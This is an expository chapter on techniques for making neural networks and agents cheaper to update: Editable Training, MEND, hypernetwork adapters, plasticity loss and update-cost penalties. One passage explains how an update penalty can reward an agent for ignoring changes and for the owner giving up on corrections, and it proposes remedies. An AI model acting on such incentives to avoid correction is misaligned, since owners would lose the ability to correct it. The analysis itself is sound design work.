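Designers can also make a system easier to update by changing its training objective, without changing its structure or stored data. Many settings of a network's weights perform equally well on current tasks, and ordinary training doesn't favor the ones that are easy to correct later. One remedy is to simulate updates during training. The program makes a trial correction, measures how much work it took and what else it changed, and adjusts the original weights so that the next correction takes less work and has fewer side effects.

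Such training can reduce side effects in the rubbish-collection model, which worked out each collection day from a feature shared by all collections and a separate feature for each kind of rubbish. Let the shared feature have strength s, so the question about glass is (s, 1, 0) and the one about paper is (s, 0, 1). Moving the glass collection by two days then also moves the paper collection by 2s²/(1 + s²) days, which is one day if s is 1 and 0.4 days if s is 0.5. Both versions can give the same answers before the correction, because larger weights can make up for a weaker feature. If the training loss includes the square of this side effect, that term has a slope of 2 at s = 1, so a training step of size 0.1 lowers s to 0.8 and the side effect to 0.78 days.

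As with separate features, the drawback appears if the council moves both collections, so the simulated updates have to resemble the real ones.

### Editable Training

The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains a system to be good at further learning. A well-known method from 2017, MAML, looks for starting weights θ from which a gradient step on any of several tasks gives a good result. It minimises

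Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is the step size. OML, from 2019, extended this to continual learning by training a network's lower layers so that a long series of updates to its upper layers causes little interference. Both methods score the network only after it has updated. A system already in use also has to perform well before the update, and nobody wants a correction to alter its other answers.

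Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, added both requirements. For an input x and a desired answer y*, they define

l(θ) = maxᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, θ) − log p(y* | x, θ),

which compares the network's favourite answer with the desired one. If the network gives its favourite a probability of 0.6 and the desired answer 0.2, l is log 3, or about 1.1. It falls to zero when the desired answer becomes the favourite. The gradient editor repeats the step θ ← θ − α∇l(θ) until l reaches zero or the editor runs out of steps.

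Each round of Editable Training has four stages:

1. The program computes the ordinary loss, L_base, on a batch of training examples.
2. It picks an example and a random label, as if somebody had asked for that correction.
3. It runs the gradient editor for up to ten steps, which gives edited weights θ̂.
4. It compares the edited network with the original, adjusts the original weights θ, and discards θ̂.

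The adjustment in the last stage lowers the objective

L_base + c_edit L_edit + c_loc L_loc.

L_edit is what remains of l after the edit, so it is zero if the edit succeeded in time. L_loc uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the edited network's predictions on ordinary inputs have moved from the original's. The constants c_edit and c_loc set the weight of ease of editing and locality relative to present performance.

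To lower this objective, the program has to work out how different starting weights would have changed the edit. It does so by backpropagating through the editor's steps. For a single step, the chain rule gives the slope of any loss L at the edited weights, with respect to the original ones, as

(I − αH)∇L(θ̂),

where H contains the second derivatives of l. The αH term accounts for the fact that an edit from different weights would have followed a different gradient. Training can set the step size α in the same way.

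Sinitsin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They made 1,000 separate edits, each giving a random label to one test image, and measured how much each edit changed the error rate on all 10,000 test images. RMSProp, in the table, is an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

| Training | Editor | Error before any edit | Change in error per edit | Steps per edit |
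|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain gradient steps, all layers | 6.3% | 3.8 points | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, one group of layers | 6.3% | 1.77 points | 3.1 |
| Ordinary | The same, with a penalty for moving important weights | 6.3% | 1.24 points | 4.0 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | RMSProp, one group of layers | 6.31% | 0.86 points | 4.1 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | RMSProp, one group of layers | 7.19% | 0.65 points | 4.8 |

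With the smaller locality weight, Editable Training cut the side effects of an edit from about 177 images to 86, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sinitsin and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, since most networks have more weights than their task needs. But a better editor achieved nearly as much without any special training, so a designer should improve the editor first. Switching from plain gradient steps to RMSProp on one group of layers cut the side effects by about half, and the penalty for moving important weights brought them down to 1.24 points, although 1.9% of those edits failed.

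The larger locality weight is harder to justify. It prevents side effects on another 21 images per edit but adds 88 errors before any edit is made. Even if side effects added up from one edit to the next, it would take five edits to offset those errors.

Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. For a network that normally takes 20 GPU-hours to train, that adds 30 GPU-hours. If each edit then saves half a GPU-hour of repair, the savings match the extra training time after 60 edits.

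Owners of a trained network can instead fine-tune it to be easy to edit. On ImageNet, this took under 48 hours on one graphics card, and each later edit took less than 150 milliseconds. When the edits changed existing layers of a ResNet-18 network, fine-tuning lowered side effects only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. When the network had an extra layer to hold the edits, fine-tuning with simulated edits lowered side effects to 0.57 points, compared with 2.80 after similar fine-tuning without simulated edits. The benefit therefore depended on having a separate place to store the edits, which sparse memory fine-tuning also provides.

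### Training a separate editor

Editable Training uses a lot of memory because it has to store the intermediate results of every simulated edit. It also changes the model before anyone has asked for a correction. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, avoids both problems by training a small separate network to make the edits, instead of training the model itself.

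When someone supplies a correction, the program computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, and the editor turns this into a better-targeted change. Rewriting a whole gradient would be impractical, since a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. But for a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is always the product of a column and a row, δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to its output. The editor only has to convert these 20,000 numbers into a new pair, δ̃ and ũ, and the edited matrix is

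W − αδ̃ũᵀ.

For longer texts, the program adds up the changes for all the tokens.

The editor trains on simulated corrections, each paired with a rephrased version of the same question and an unrelated question. Its loss rewards the right answer to the rephrased question and penalises any change in the answer to the unrelated one. The loss needs no L_base term because the model stays the same until somebody edits it.

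Training the editor took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than ten billion weights. On GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, 88% of MEND's edits succeeded, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on the correction, and MEND raised perplexity on other text by a quarter as much. On an 11-billion-weight question-answering model, the difference in success rate was much smaller, 89% against 87%. Editable Training needed too much memory to run on models of this size. It could run on a language model with 82 million weights, and there it did better than MEND. Its success rate was 93% against MEND's 86%, and it did less than half as much damage to other text.

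MEND also had an advantage in making several corrections at once. The table shows the share of successful edits on a question-answering model with 139 million weights.

| Edits made at once | Editable Training | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 25 | 35% | 89% |
| 125 | 11% | 67% |

This comparison may be unfair to Editable Training, because Mitchell and colleagues limited it to one gradient step per edit to save computation, while Sinitsin and colleagues had allowed ten. A third of MEND's edits failed when 125 were made at once, so a developer with hundreds of corrections should make them in smaller groups or retrain the model.

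A simple cache did surprisingly well, matching MEND on the standard set of questions. It stored each correction and used it whenever the model's internal representation of a new question was close enough to the stored one. On a harder set, it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 66% for MEND, and it failed almost completely when the task was to continue a passage of text. Storing the correction in a table is usually enough for a fact like the glass collection day.

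A trained editor is also a kind of cached quantity, because it depends on the model weights it was trained on. After a large update to the model, the owner should check that the editor still works and may have to retrain it.

### Networks that write an adapter in one pass

MEND still computes a gradient for each correction. Newer methods skip this step by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. Most of these hypernetworks output a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of several frozen weight matrices. At rank 8, the adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 66,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix.

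In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a short description of a task. The training set contained 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each. At each step, the hypernetwork generated an adapter for one of these tasks, and they adjusted the hypernetwork according to how well the adapted model did on that task. They then tested it on benchmarks outside the training tasks. The table gives the average score on eight of these benchmarks for a model with seven billion weights.

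| Adapter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 |
| Written by Text-to-LoRA from a description | 73.9 |
| Trained on the benchmark's own data | 75.8 |

With Text-to-LoRA, a description of the task replaces both a dataset and a training run, and the result is only about two points worse. But a single adapter for all tasks gives 11.9 of the 13.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains. Owners who expect only a few new tasks that are similar to old ones may not need a hypernetwork.

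The same group's *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters from documents. It is trained to approximate context distillation, a slower method that trains a model to answer without the document as it would with the document in its prompt. In the table, 100% means answering as well as the original model does with the document in its prompt.

| Method | Quality | Time per document | Extra memory |
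|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 0.2 seconds | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 0.6 seconds | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds | 79.4 GB |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation with the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB |

The last row is an upper limit, since in practice nobody knows the questions in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation with hundreds or thousands of generated questions would outperform Doc-to-LoRA, but in another test even 100 questions took more than ten minutes per document.

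Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of computation up front. It has 309 million trainable weights and learned from millions of pieces of text. If training took 1,000 GPU-hours and each document then saved 465 seconds, the time saved would match the training time after about 7,700 documents. One household will never supply that many, but a robot maker could train the hypernetwork once and use it for every robot it sells.

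| Method | Work before any update | Work for one update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training | About 2.5 times ordinary training | A few gradient steps | Half the side effects of the best plain editor |
| MEND | Less than a day on one GPU | One gradient and one pass through the editor | 81% to 89% of single edits succeed on large models |
| Text-to-LoRA | Training on 479 tasks | A description and one pass | About two points below a trained adapter |
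| Doc-to-LoRA | Training on millions of texts | A document and one pass | About 85% as good as reading the document |

With Editable Training, the model's developer does the extra work, and any loss in performance affects every user, including those who never request an edit. The other three methods let whoever wants the updates do the extra work later, and the model stays unchanged until the first update.

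Several groups extended these adapter writers in 2026. Good datasets that pair documents with questions are rare, so *SHINE* (2026) first trains its hypernetwork to write adapters from which the model can reconstruct the original text, then trains it for answering questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer independently. *vSFT* (2026) reports that others have used hypernetworks to absorb code repositories and agents' skills. Its own method repeatedly updates an agent's weights from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. The paper also notes that an owner can store and edit the text and generate the adapter only when needed. Correcting the sentence about Thursday and regenerating the adapter would then completely replace the old version.

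Combining adapters is harder. A robot that gets one adapter for each document soon has too many to store. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to merge them into one adapter of fixed size. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning on different documents point in nearly unrelated directions, but those generated by a hypernetwork overlap strongly, so by the overlap rule they are more likely to interfere with each other. Merging the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents and then generating one adapter from the result consistently worked better than merging the finished adapters.

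### When real updates differ from the simulated ones

Any of these methods can fail if the real updates differ from the ones simulated in training. Sinitsin and colleagues measured this effect by correcting networks' errors on 1,000 photographs that image classifiers nearly always get wrong. The networks had trained with different kinds of simulated edit.

| Simulated edits during training | Change in error per real edit |
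|---|---|
| None, original network | 4.54 points |
| None, but similar fine-tuning | 1.62 points |
| Random labels | 0.31 points |
| Labels as plausible to the network as in real mistakes | 0.15 points |
| Real mistakes of the same kind | 0.17 points |

Training on even unrealistic edits helped a great deal here, and making the labels plausible halved the remaining side effects. Training on 6,500 real mistakes was no better than training on plausible edits. The robot's maker may therefore only need to know what sort of correction to expect. For example, practising a change from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is more useful than practising a change from "Tuesday" to "teapot".

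The choice of unrelated inputs also matters. Mitchell and colleagues trained MEND with random questions as examples of what an edit should not change, and these were too easy. In one test, they corrected the maker of the Astra to Opel. The model's answers for the Mustang and the Wrangler were still right, but its answers for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf were now Opel too. They suggest training with harder examples. For an edit to the glass collection, a question about the paper collection would be a better check than one about cups.

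An adapter writer given the wrong input can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. In one experiment, a version of Text-to-LoRA averaged 73.3 with descriptions from its training and 72.2 with new descriptions of the same tasks. With descriptions of other tasks, it averaged 51.4, below the unadapted model's 55.8. Doc-to-LoRA was trained to absorb a document, with the question left in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two, its answers still contained 59% of the right words on average, compared with 74% in normal use, but they were so long that only 4% of their words were right, down from 72%. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the hypernetwork may have learned to write adapters as if every later question will concern the document. If so, an adapter about the hotel's laundry rules could affect how the robot answers questions about the garden.

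### Loss of plasticity as a running cost

Most developers never simulate an update, but their ordinary training choices still affect how expensive later updates are. One way is through loss of plasticity. If each update raises the training needed for the next by a fraction g, then n updates take

c[(1 + g)ⁿ − 1]/g

instead of nc, where c is the cost of the first. With 48 updates and an increase of just 2% each time, the total is 65% higher than if the cost had stayed the same.

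Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that image networks become worse at learning as they train on a series of new datasets. Continually resetting the least useful parts of the network to random values countered this. Keeping the weights small also helped, as in Ash and Adams's shrink and perturb method. In the language-model experiments of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the decline came later and was milder, so the 2% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

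Longer pretraining can also make a language model harder to update. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, using the learning rate that gave the best result on that task. OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights, kept improving as a base model up to three trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from three trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had little or no benefit for this purpose.

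Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that the same noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. In a simplified mathematical model, a network learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. With noise of variance γ² in each weight of a network with d inputs, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least

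(2dγ² − σ)σ.

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a pattern of strength 0.3 raises that loss by at least 0.06, because the fragility it adds outweighs its contribution. A pattern of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 3. Further pretraining therefore helps until the remaining patterns are too weak to survive an update.

### How far the overtraining result goes

The effect is small, and the clearest evidence from a full-sized language model comes from OLMo-1B, which began to get worse at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. The researchers did not find the effect in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model at up to three trillion tokens, but that model had seen far less text for its size. If the same ratio held, the larger model would begin to get worse only at about 17 trillion tokens, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds.

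The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single training run in which the learning rate kept falling, so later checkpoints differed in more than the amount of text. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They report detailed results for the 30-million-weight models on six fine-tuning tasks. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and worse at the fine-tuning task itself on two.

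Smaller fine-tuning steps can delay or prevent the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examined this trade-off in four models with about a billion weights each. Among fine-tuned models that had reached the same training loss, those trained with smaller steps kept more of their general abilities. Doubling the step size roughly doubles how far each step shifts the model's internal representations, but less than doubles the reduction in loss. If the reduction is 1.5 times as large, reaching the same loss with the larger steps shifts the representations a third further. Smaller steps require more computation, but this can take fewer resources than repairing side effects.

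Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining mainly to the falling learning rate rather than the amount of text. They explain this by sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the final weights. With a learning rate of η, plain gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 20 at a rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01. If a later update moves a weight by 0.1 in the steepest direction, the loss rises by half the sharpness times 0.1², which is 0.1 at the first limit and 1 at the second. A model that finishes training at a low learning rate can therefore end up where later changes do more damage.

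There is no proof that large language models follow this rule exactly, since they use more complicated optimisers. The final learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models became more sensitive when trained on more text, even though their final learning rate was always zero.

### Training choices that preserve plasticity

If the falling learning rate is part of the problem, developers could leave it high. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained this way do better after fine-tuning, even though lowering the rate normally improves the base model. Its experiments include models with one billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, about 100 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size.

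Weight decay is another option that adds little compute. At each training step, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times a constant λ that developers usually set to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table compares the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the λ that gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

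| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a developer who chose λ by pretraining loss alone would have picked a model that learned less well later. Changing λ adds no training computation, so the only drawback is a slightly worse base model. The best λ was lower with longer training, and Han and colleagues did not test anything near the 2,500 tokens per weight at which OLMo-1B began to degrade.

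They measure plasticity by how well a model performs on a task after fine-tuning on it, which leaves out what the model forgets. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as too plastic, because they pick up new features readily and lose old ones. A training choice that helps a model learn faster could therefore also make it forget faster, so a developer needs to measure both.

Instead of choosing between a falling learning rate and a constant one, developers can start later updates from a checkpoint saved before the rate fell, as LLM-jp-4's developers did. If Rofin and colleagues are right about sharpness, those updates should also do less damage than updates to the finished model.

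## Putting update cost into an agent's own objective

In all the designs so far, people decide how much effort to put into making later updates easier. An agent that stays in use for years has to make some of these decisions itself. While it charges at night, the household robot could rehearse old skills, learn from the day's mistakes or tidy its library of routines, but it may not have time for all three. To choose well, it needs an objective that accounts for the resources learning uses. A designer can limit the agent's computation, penalize it for each change, or choose between agents by how well their successors do.

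### Maximising reward under a compute limit

Researchers usually judge continual learning by separate abilities, such as how well a system remembers old tasks or how quickly it learns new ones. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single objective that covers them all. The agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future,

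r̄ = lim inf E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T] as T → ∞,

while using no more than a fixed amount of computation at each time step. Here R_t is the reward at step t and E is the expected value. The lim inf is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, so the objective has a definite value even if the average never settles.

The problem is hard because computation and memory are limited, so whatever an agent uses to keep old knowledge is unavailable for learning something new. With unlimited computation and memory, it could retrain from scratch on all its experience after every observation, and would never forget anything or lose plasticity.

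Forgetting what never recurs is therefore not a failure. Once the robot has moved to another home, its future rewards don't depend on the old floor plan, so forgetting that plan leaves its average reward unchanged and frees capacity for the new one. A standard test of continual learning would count this as forgetting, because it retests the robot on every earlier task.

Even knowledge that an agent will need again can be worth forgetting. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, electricity prices follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large network learns both patterns and then stops changing, but a network too small to hold both does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

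Whether an agent should keep a skill depends partly on how long the skill will go unused. If rehearsing a robot's routine for putting up a Christmas tree takes 1 GPU-hour a month, keeping it from one December to the next takes about 12, so the robot should keep the routine only if relearning it would take more than that. An agent can make this choice in advance if it can predict which tasks will recur and when.

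### Dividing a limited memory

Memory can be the binding limit instead of computation. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, worked out how an agent should divide its memory in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The agent predicts several hidden quantities that drift over time, using noisy observations, and tries to minimise its squared error. It knows how the quantities tend to drift, but can retain only B bits of information about what it has observed:

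I(S_t; H_t) ≤ B,

where H_t is everything the agent has observed, S_t is what it keeps, and I is the mutual information between them.

In the simplest version, an independent quantity i receives

B_i = ½ log₂(λ_i/θ) bits if λ_i is greater than θ, and none otherwise.

Here λ_i is how much the best possible estimate of the quantity varies, and θ is a threshold that makes the shares add up to B. With three bits to divide between quantities whose λ values are 16, 4 and 0.5, the threshold is 1. The first quantity gets two bits, the second gets one and the third gets none. Each bit cuts a quantity's squared error due to limited memory to a quarter, so the last bit given to either of the first two lowers that error from 4 to 1. Giving that bit to the third quantity would lower its error by less than 0.4.

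The formula depends on how much the agent's best estimate varies, not on how much the quantity itself varies. If the agent can hardly observe a quantity, its best estimate barely changes, so there is little worth remembering even if the quantity changes a lot. A designer can rescale the quantities so that errors on the important ones count for more.

This version ignores the practical restriction that the agent must compute each new memory from the previous one and the latest observation. Wen and colleagues give conditions under which the restriction does no harm, and show that these conditions always hold when there is only one quantity to track. But the limit applies to how much the agent retains, not to how much work it takes to update, which can differ greatly between two systems that each retain three bits.

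### Charging for each change

A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes something. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a solar panel whose controller runs on the panel's own electricity. The owner wants to maximise the power sent to the grid, so the controller's reward should be the power generated minus the power its computation uses.

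They tested such a penalty on 46 Atari video games. The agent chose an action and how long to repeat it, from 5 to 40 frames, and was penalised for each new decision. Each decision triggered a cycle of observing, acting, storing experience and learning, so the penalty covered updates as well as actions. The agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for a standard agent, and scored higher in 75% of the games. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often also saw more of each game. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use less computation without playing worse, but it didn't test what they would do if they could keep acting and skip only the learning.

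Theoretical work on switching costs studies how a penalty for each change should affect when an agent changes. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single option. If the rewards can shift in the worst possible way for the agent, the regret of a good method grows roughly as √T over T rounds.

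Now suppose each switch between options adds 1 to the agent's loss. The agent can switch less often by keeping each choice for a block of τ rounds. It then makes only T/τ separate choices, so its regret from learning is about τ√(T/τ) = √(Tτ), and switching adds at most T/τ. These two amounts are equal when τ is the cube root of T, and their total then grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the best block is about 100 rounds long. Ignoring constant factors, the agent loses about 10,000 to slower learning and up to 10,000 to switching, compared with 1,000 if switches added no loss. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a slightly lower rate of (T/log T)^(2/3).

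In a stable environment, where the reward probabilities stay fixed, the best achievable regret in the long run does not depend on the switching cost, according to *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The agent needs to try inferior options less and less often, and it can group those trials together.

Low-switching reinforcement learning replaces the penalty for updating with a cap on how often an agent may change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, about log T changes are enough to match methods that update continually. An agent can keep the number this low by updating only when its data has doubled, which means about 20 updates for a million samples. Fewer changes mainly reduce the work of checking, since somebody has to evaluate each new policy for safety before the agent uses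 it. They don't reduce computation, because the agent trains more between changes.

This schedule would work badly for the household robot. If the robot updated on day 512 and not again until day 1,024, and the glass collection day changed on day 513, it would put the box out on the wrong evening for nearly 17 months.

### Charging by the size of the change

A charge can also depend on how far an agent's beliefs move. A natural measure is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. Let p be the agent's old belief, and let it choose the new belief q that maximises

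E_q[log likelihood of the evidence] − κ KL(q‖p).

When κ is 1, the result is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. A higher κ penalizes revision more. For two possibilities, the new odds are the old odds times the strength of the evidence raised to the power 1/κ.

For example, the robot may be 90% sure that glass goes out on Tuesday when it sees evidence that is 81 times as likely if the day has moved to Thursday. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of Thursday rise from 1/9 to 9, so the robot becomes 90% sure of the new day. With κ at 2, the odds rise only to 1, and the robot is undecided. Confirmation bias, people's tendency to discount evidence against what they already believe, may be partly a reasonable response to such an update cost.

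The KL divergence is almost flat around the old belief, so the first small step adds almost no penalty, and the agent always moves at least part of the way. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would make the robot 90% sure of Thursday. But with a fixed penalty per update, the agent may not move at all.

The divergence does not measure the work an update takes. When "Tuesday" changes to "Thursday", the divergence is equally large whether the robot stores the day in one table entry or in five skills. Editable Training's penalty uses the same divergence, but only to limit an edit's side effects.

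### How an agent can save by not updating

Any penalty for updates gives an agent a reason to avoid them. Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 8 for each change in its world that it ignores, and a penalty of 10 for an update. A short-sighted robot compares the two and doesn't update. It could instead accept a penalty of 12 to reorganise its knowledge so that every later update incurs only 3. That would save 5 per change compared with ignoring it, but a robot that considers only the next change compares a total of 15 with 8 and doesn't reorganise.

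| Number of changes | Ignore them | Update each time | Reorganise, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 42 |

Reorganising is the best choice from the third change on. Over ten changes, the short-sighted robot loses 80 where it could have spent 42.

The result is worse if the damage continues. If a robot loses 8 every month by ignoring one change, and it looks only one month ahead, each month it compares that 8 with the 10 it would lose by updating, so it never updates. After a year, it has lost 96 to avoid losing 10.

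An agent can also reduce its update penalty in ways the designer never intended. If the penalty covers only changes the agent has noticed, the agent scores better by not looking for them. A penalty for every correction by its owner also rewards the agent when the owner gives up asking for corrections.

### Lengthening the horizon

The most obvious remedy is to make the agent look further ahead. If each later change counts for γ times as much as the one before, reorganising is worthwhile when 5/(1 − γ) is greater than 12, so γ must exceed 0.58. But designers usually set the discount factor per time step, and that factor must be much closer to 1. If the robot takes one step a minute and a change arrives once a week, a factor of 0.999 per step reduces next week's change to about 0.004% of its value. The robot would need a factor of about 0.99995 to reorganise.

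Average reward over an unlimited future has the opposite problem. A one-time loss doesn't change that average, whatever its size, so the robot would give up 12 million as readily as 12 to save 5 per change, even though it would take 2.4 million changes to recover the larger amount. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents score the same under their objective if they differ only in that one performs very badly for its first 10,000 steps. They suspect that this matters less when an agent has limited capacity and has to keep learning. A horizon equal to the robot's expected working life avoids both problems, and the designer's break-even condition uses the same horizon.

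### Charging for staleness

A longer horizon doesn't help if the agent's reward leaves out part of the damage. Suppose each ignored change does 8 units of harm to the owner, but the owner complains only one time in four, so the robot's reward falls by an average of 2. Ignoring m changes then lowers the robot's reward by 2m, while reorganising lowers it by 12 + 3m. The second loss is always larger, so no horizon would make reorganising the better choice for the robot. Subtracting another 6 from its reward for each ignored change brings the average penalty up to the full 8.

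If this charge is large enough to bring the total to 11, even a short-sighted robot will update, but it will spend 10 to prevent damage of only 8. It still has no reason to lower what it spends on each update, so it would spend 100 on ten changes instead of 42. A staleness charge corrects what the agent counts, and it works best with a horizon of at least three changes. Someone other than the agent should measure the staleness, for example the owner through spot checks, so that the agent gains nothing by overlooking changes.

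*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers one way to measure the loss from not updating. In its model, a population divides between two actions, and only those who choose the action that suits the current conditions have offspring. The population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches the probability that it succeeds. The growth lost in each generation by using outdated shares is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those shares. If the probability that the first action succeeds rises from 40% to 60%, a population that doesn't adjust grows about 8% less in every generation. When the outdated shares are close to the best ones, moving halfway there removes about three quarters of the loss.

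They also derive a long-run cost of adaptation. In each generation, learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap and costs 1 unit. The agent can also try n variants of its behaviour, at c units each, and keep the best. If κ(n) is the rate at which the lost growth shrinks, the cost of reaching a demanding target is roughly proportional to

C(n) = (1 + cn)/κ(n).

The table shows this calculation for an agent that closes 10% of the gap through learning, when each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

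| Variants per generation | Rate κ(n) | Cost if c = 0.5 | Cost if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 2.13 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.40 | 1.12 |

The agent should try one variant per generation if variants take a lot of work and three if they take little. It should try none only if a variant takes more than about 2.9 times as much work as learning. Doing less in each generation doesn't always reduce the total work, because the agent has to continue until it reaches the target. The formula counts only the work, so a designer would have to add the growth lost along the way. It also assumes that every attempt moves in the right direction.

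### Making some updates compulsory

Another remedy is to require the agent to update. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes a similar point about caps on policy changes. Such caps make sense only if the algorithm must also find a near-optimal policy, because otherwise the easiest way to respect a cap is to learn nothing.

The robot's owner could require it to carry out every correction and every request to delete data, and penalise it only for the work involved. The robot would then compare 10m with 12 + 3m, so reorganising would be worthwhile from the second change instead of the third. This also removes the reward for ignoring a request, though the robot would still benefit from receiving fewer of them. The rule is less suitable for changes the robot discovers by itself, because updating for every small change would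 waste computation.

### Valuing an agent by its successors

A designer can also choose between agents by how well their modified versions perform, instead of penalizing an agent for updates. Like representational empowerment, this method values a system by what it can become. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that rewrite their own harness, the code around the language model. Each rewrite creates a new agent, so repeated rewrites produce a family tree. At each step, the search algorithm must select which agent makes the next modification.

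In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are very hard to find when they are useful, so recent systems rely on test scores. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best agent so far always makes the next modification. Half of an agent's rating comes from its test score, a quarter from how little money it uses per problem and a quarter from how quickly it finishes. The rating does not include the resources needed to modify the agent. The system, SICA, raised its success rate on a set of 50 programming tasks from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000.

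A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore propose clade-metaproductivity (CMP). A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. In the simplest case, the CMP of an agent a is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], with the maximum over all a′ in the clade of a when the search ends.

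U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the expectation is over the ways the search could continue. CMP is thus the expected score of the best agent in the clade.

Nobody can know this value during the search, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates it by pooling all the test results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 24 of 80, while agent B has passed 9 of 20 and its descendants 51 of 80. A has the better score, 60% against 45%, but its estimated CMP is 36% and B's is 60%. HGM would therefore usually continue from B.

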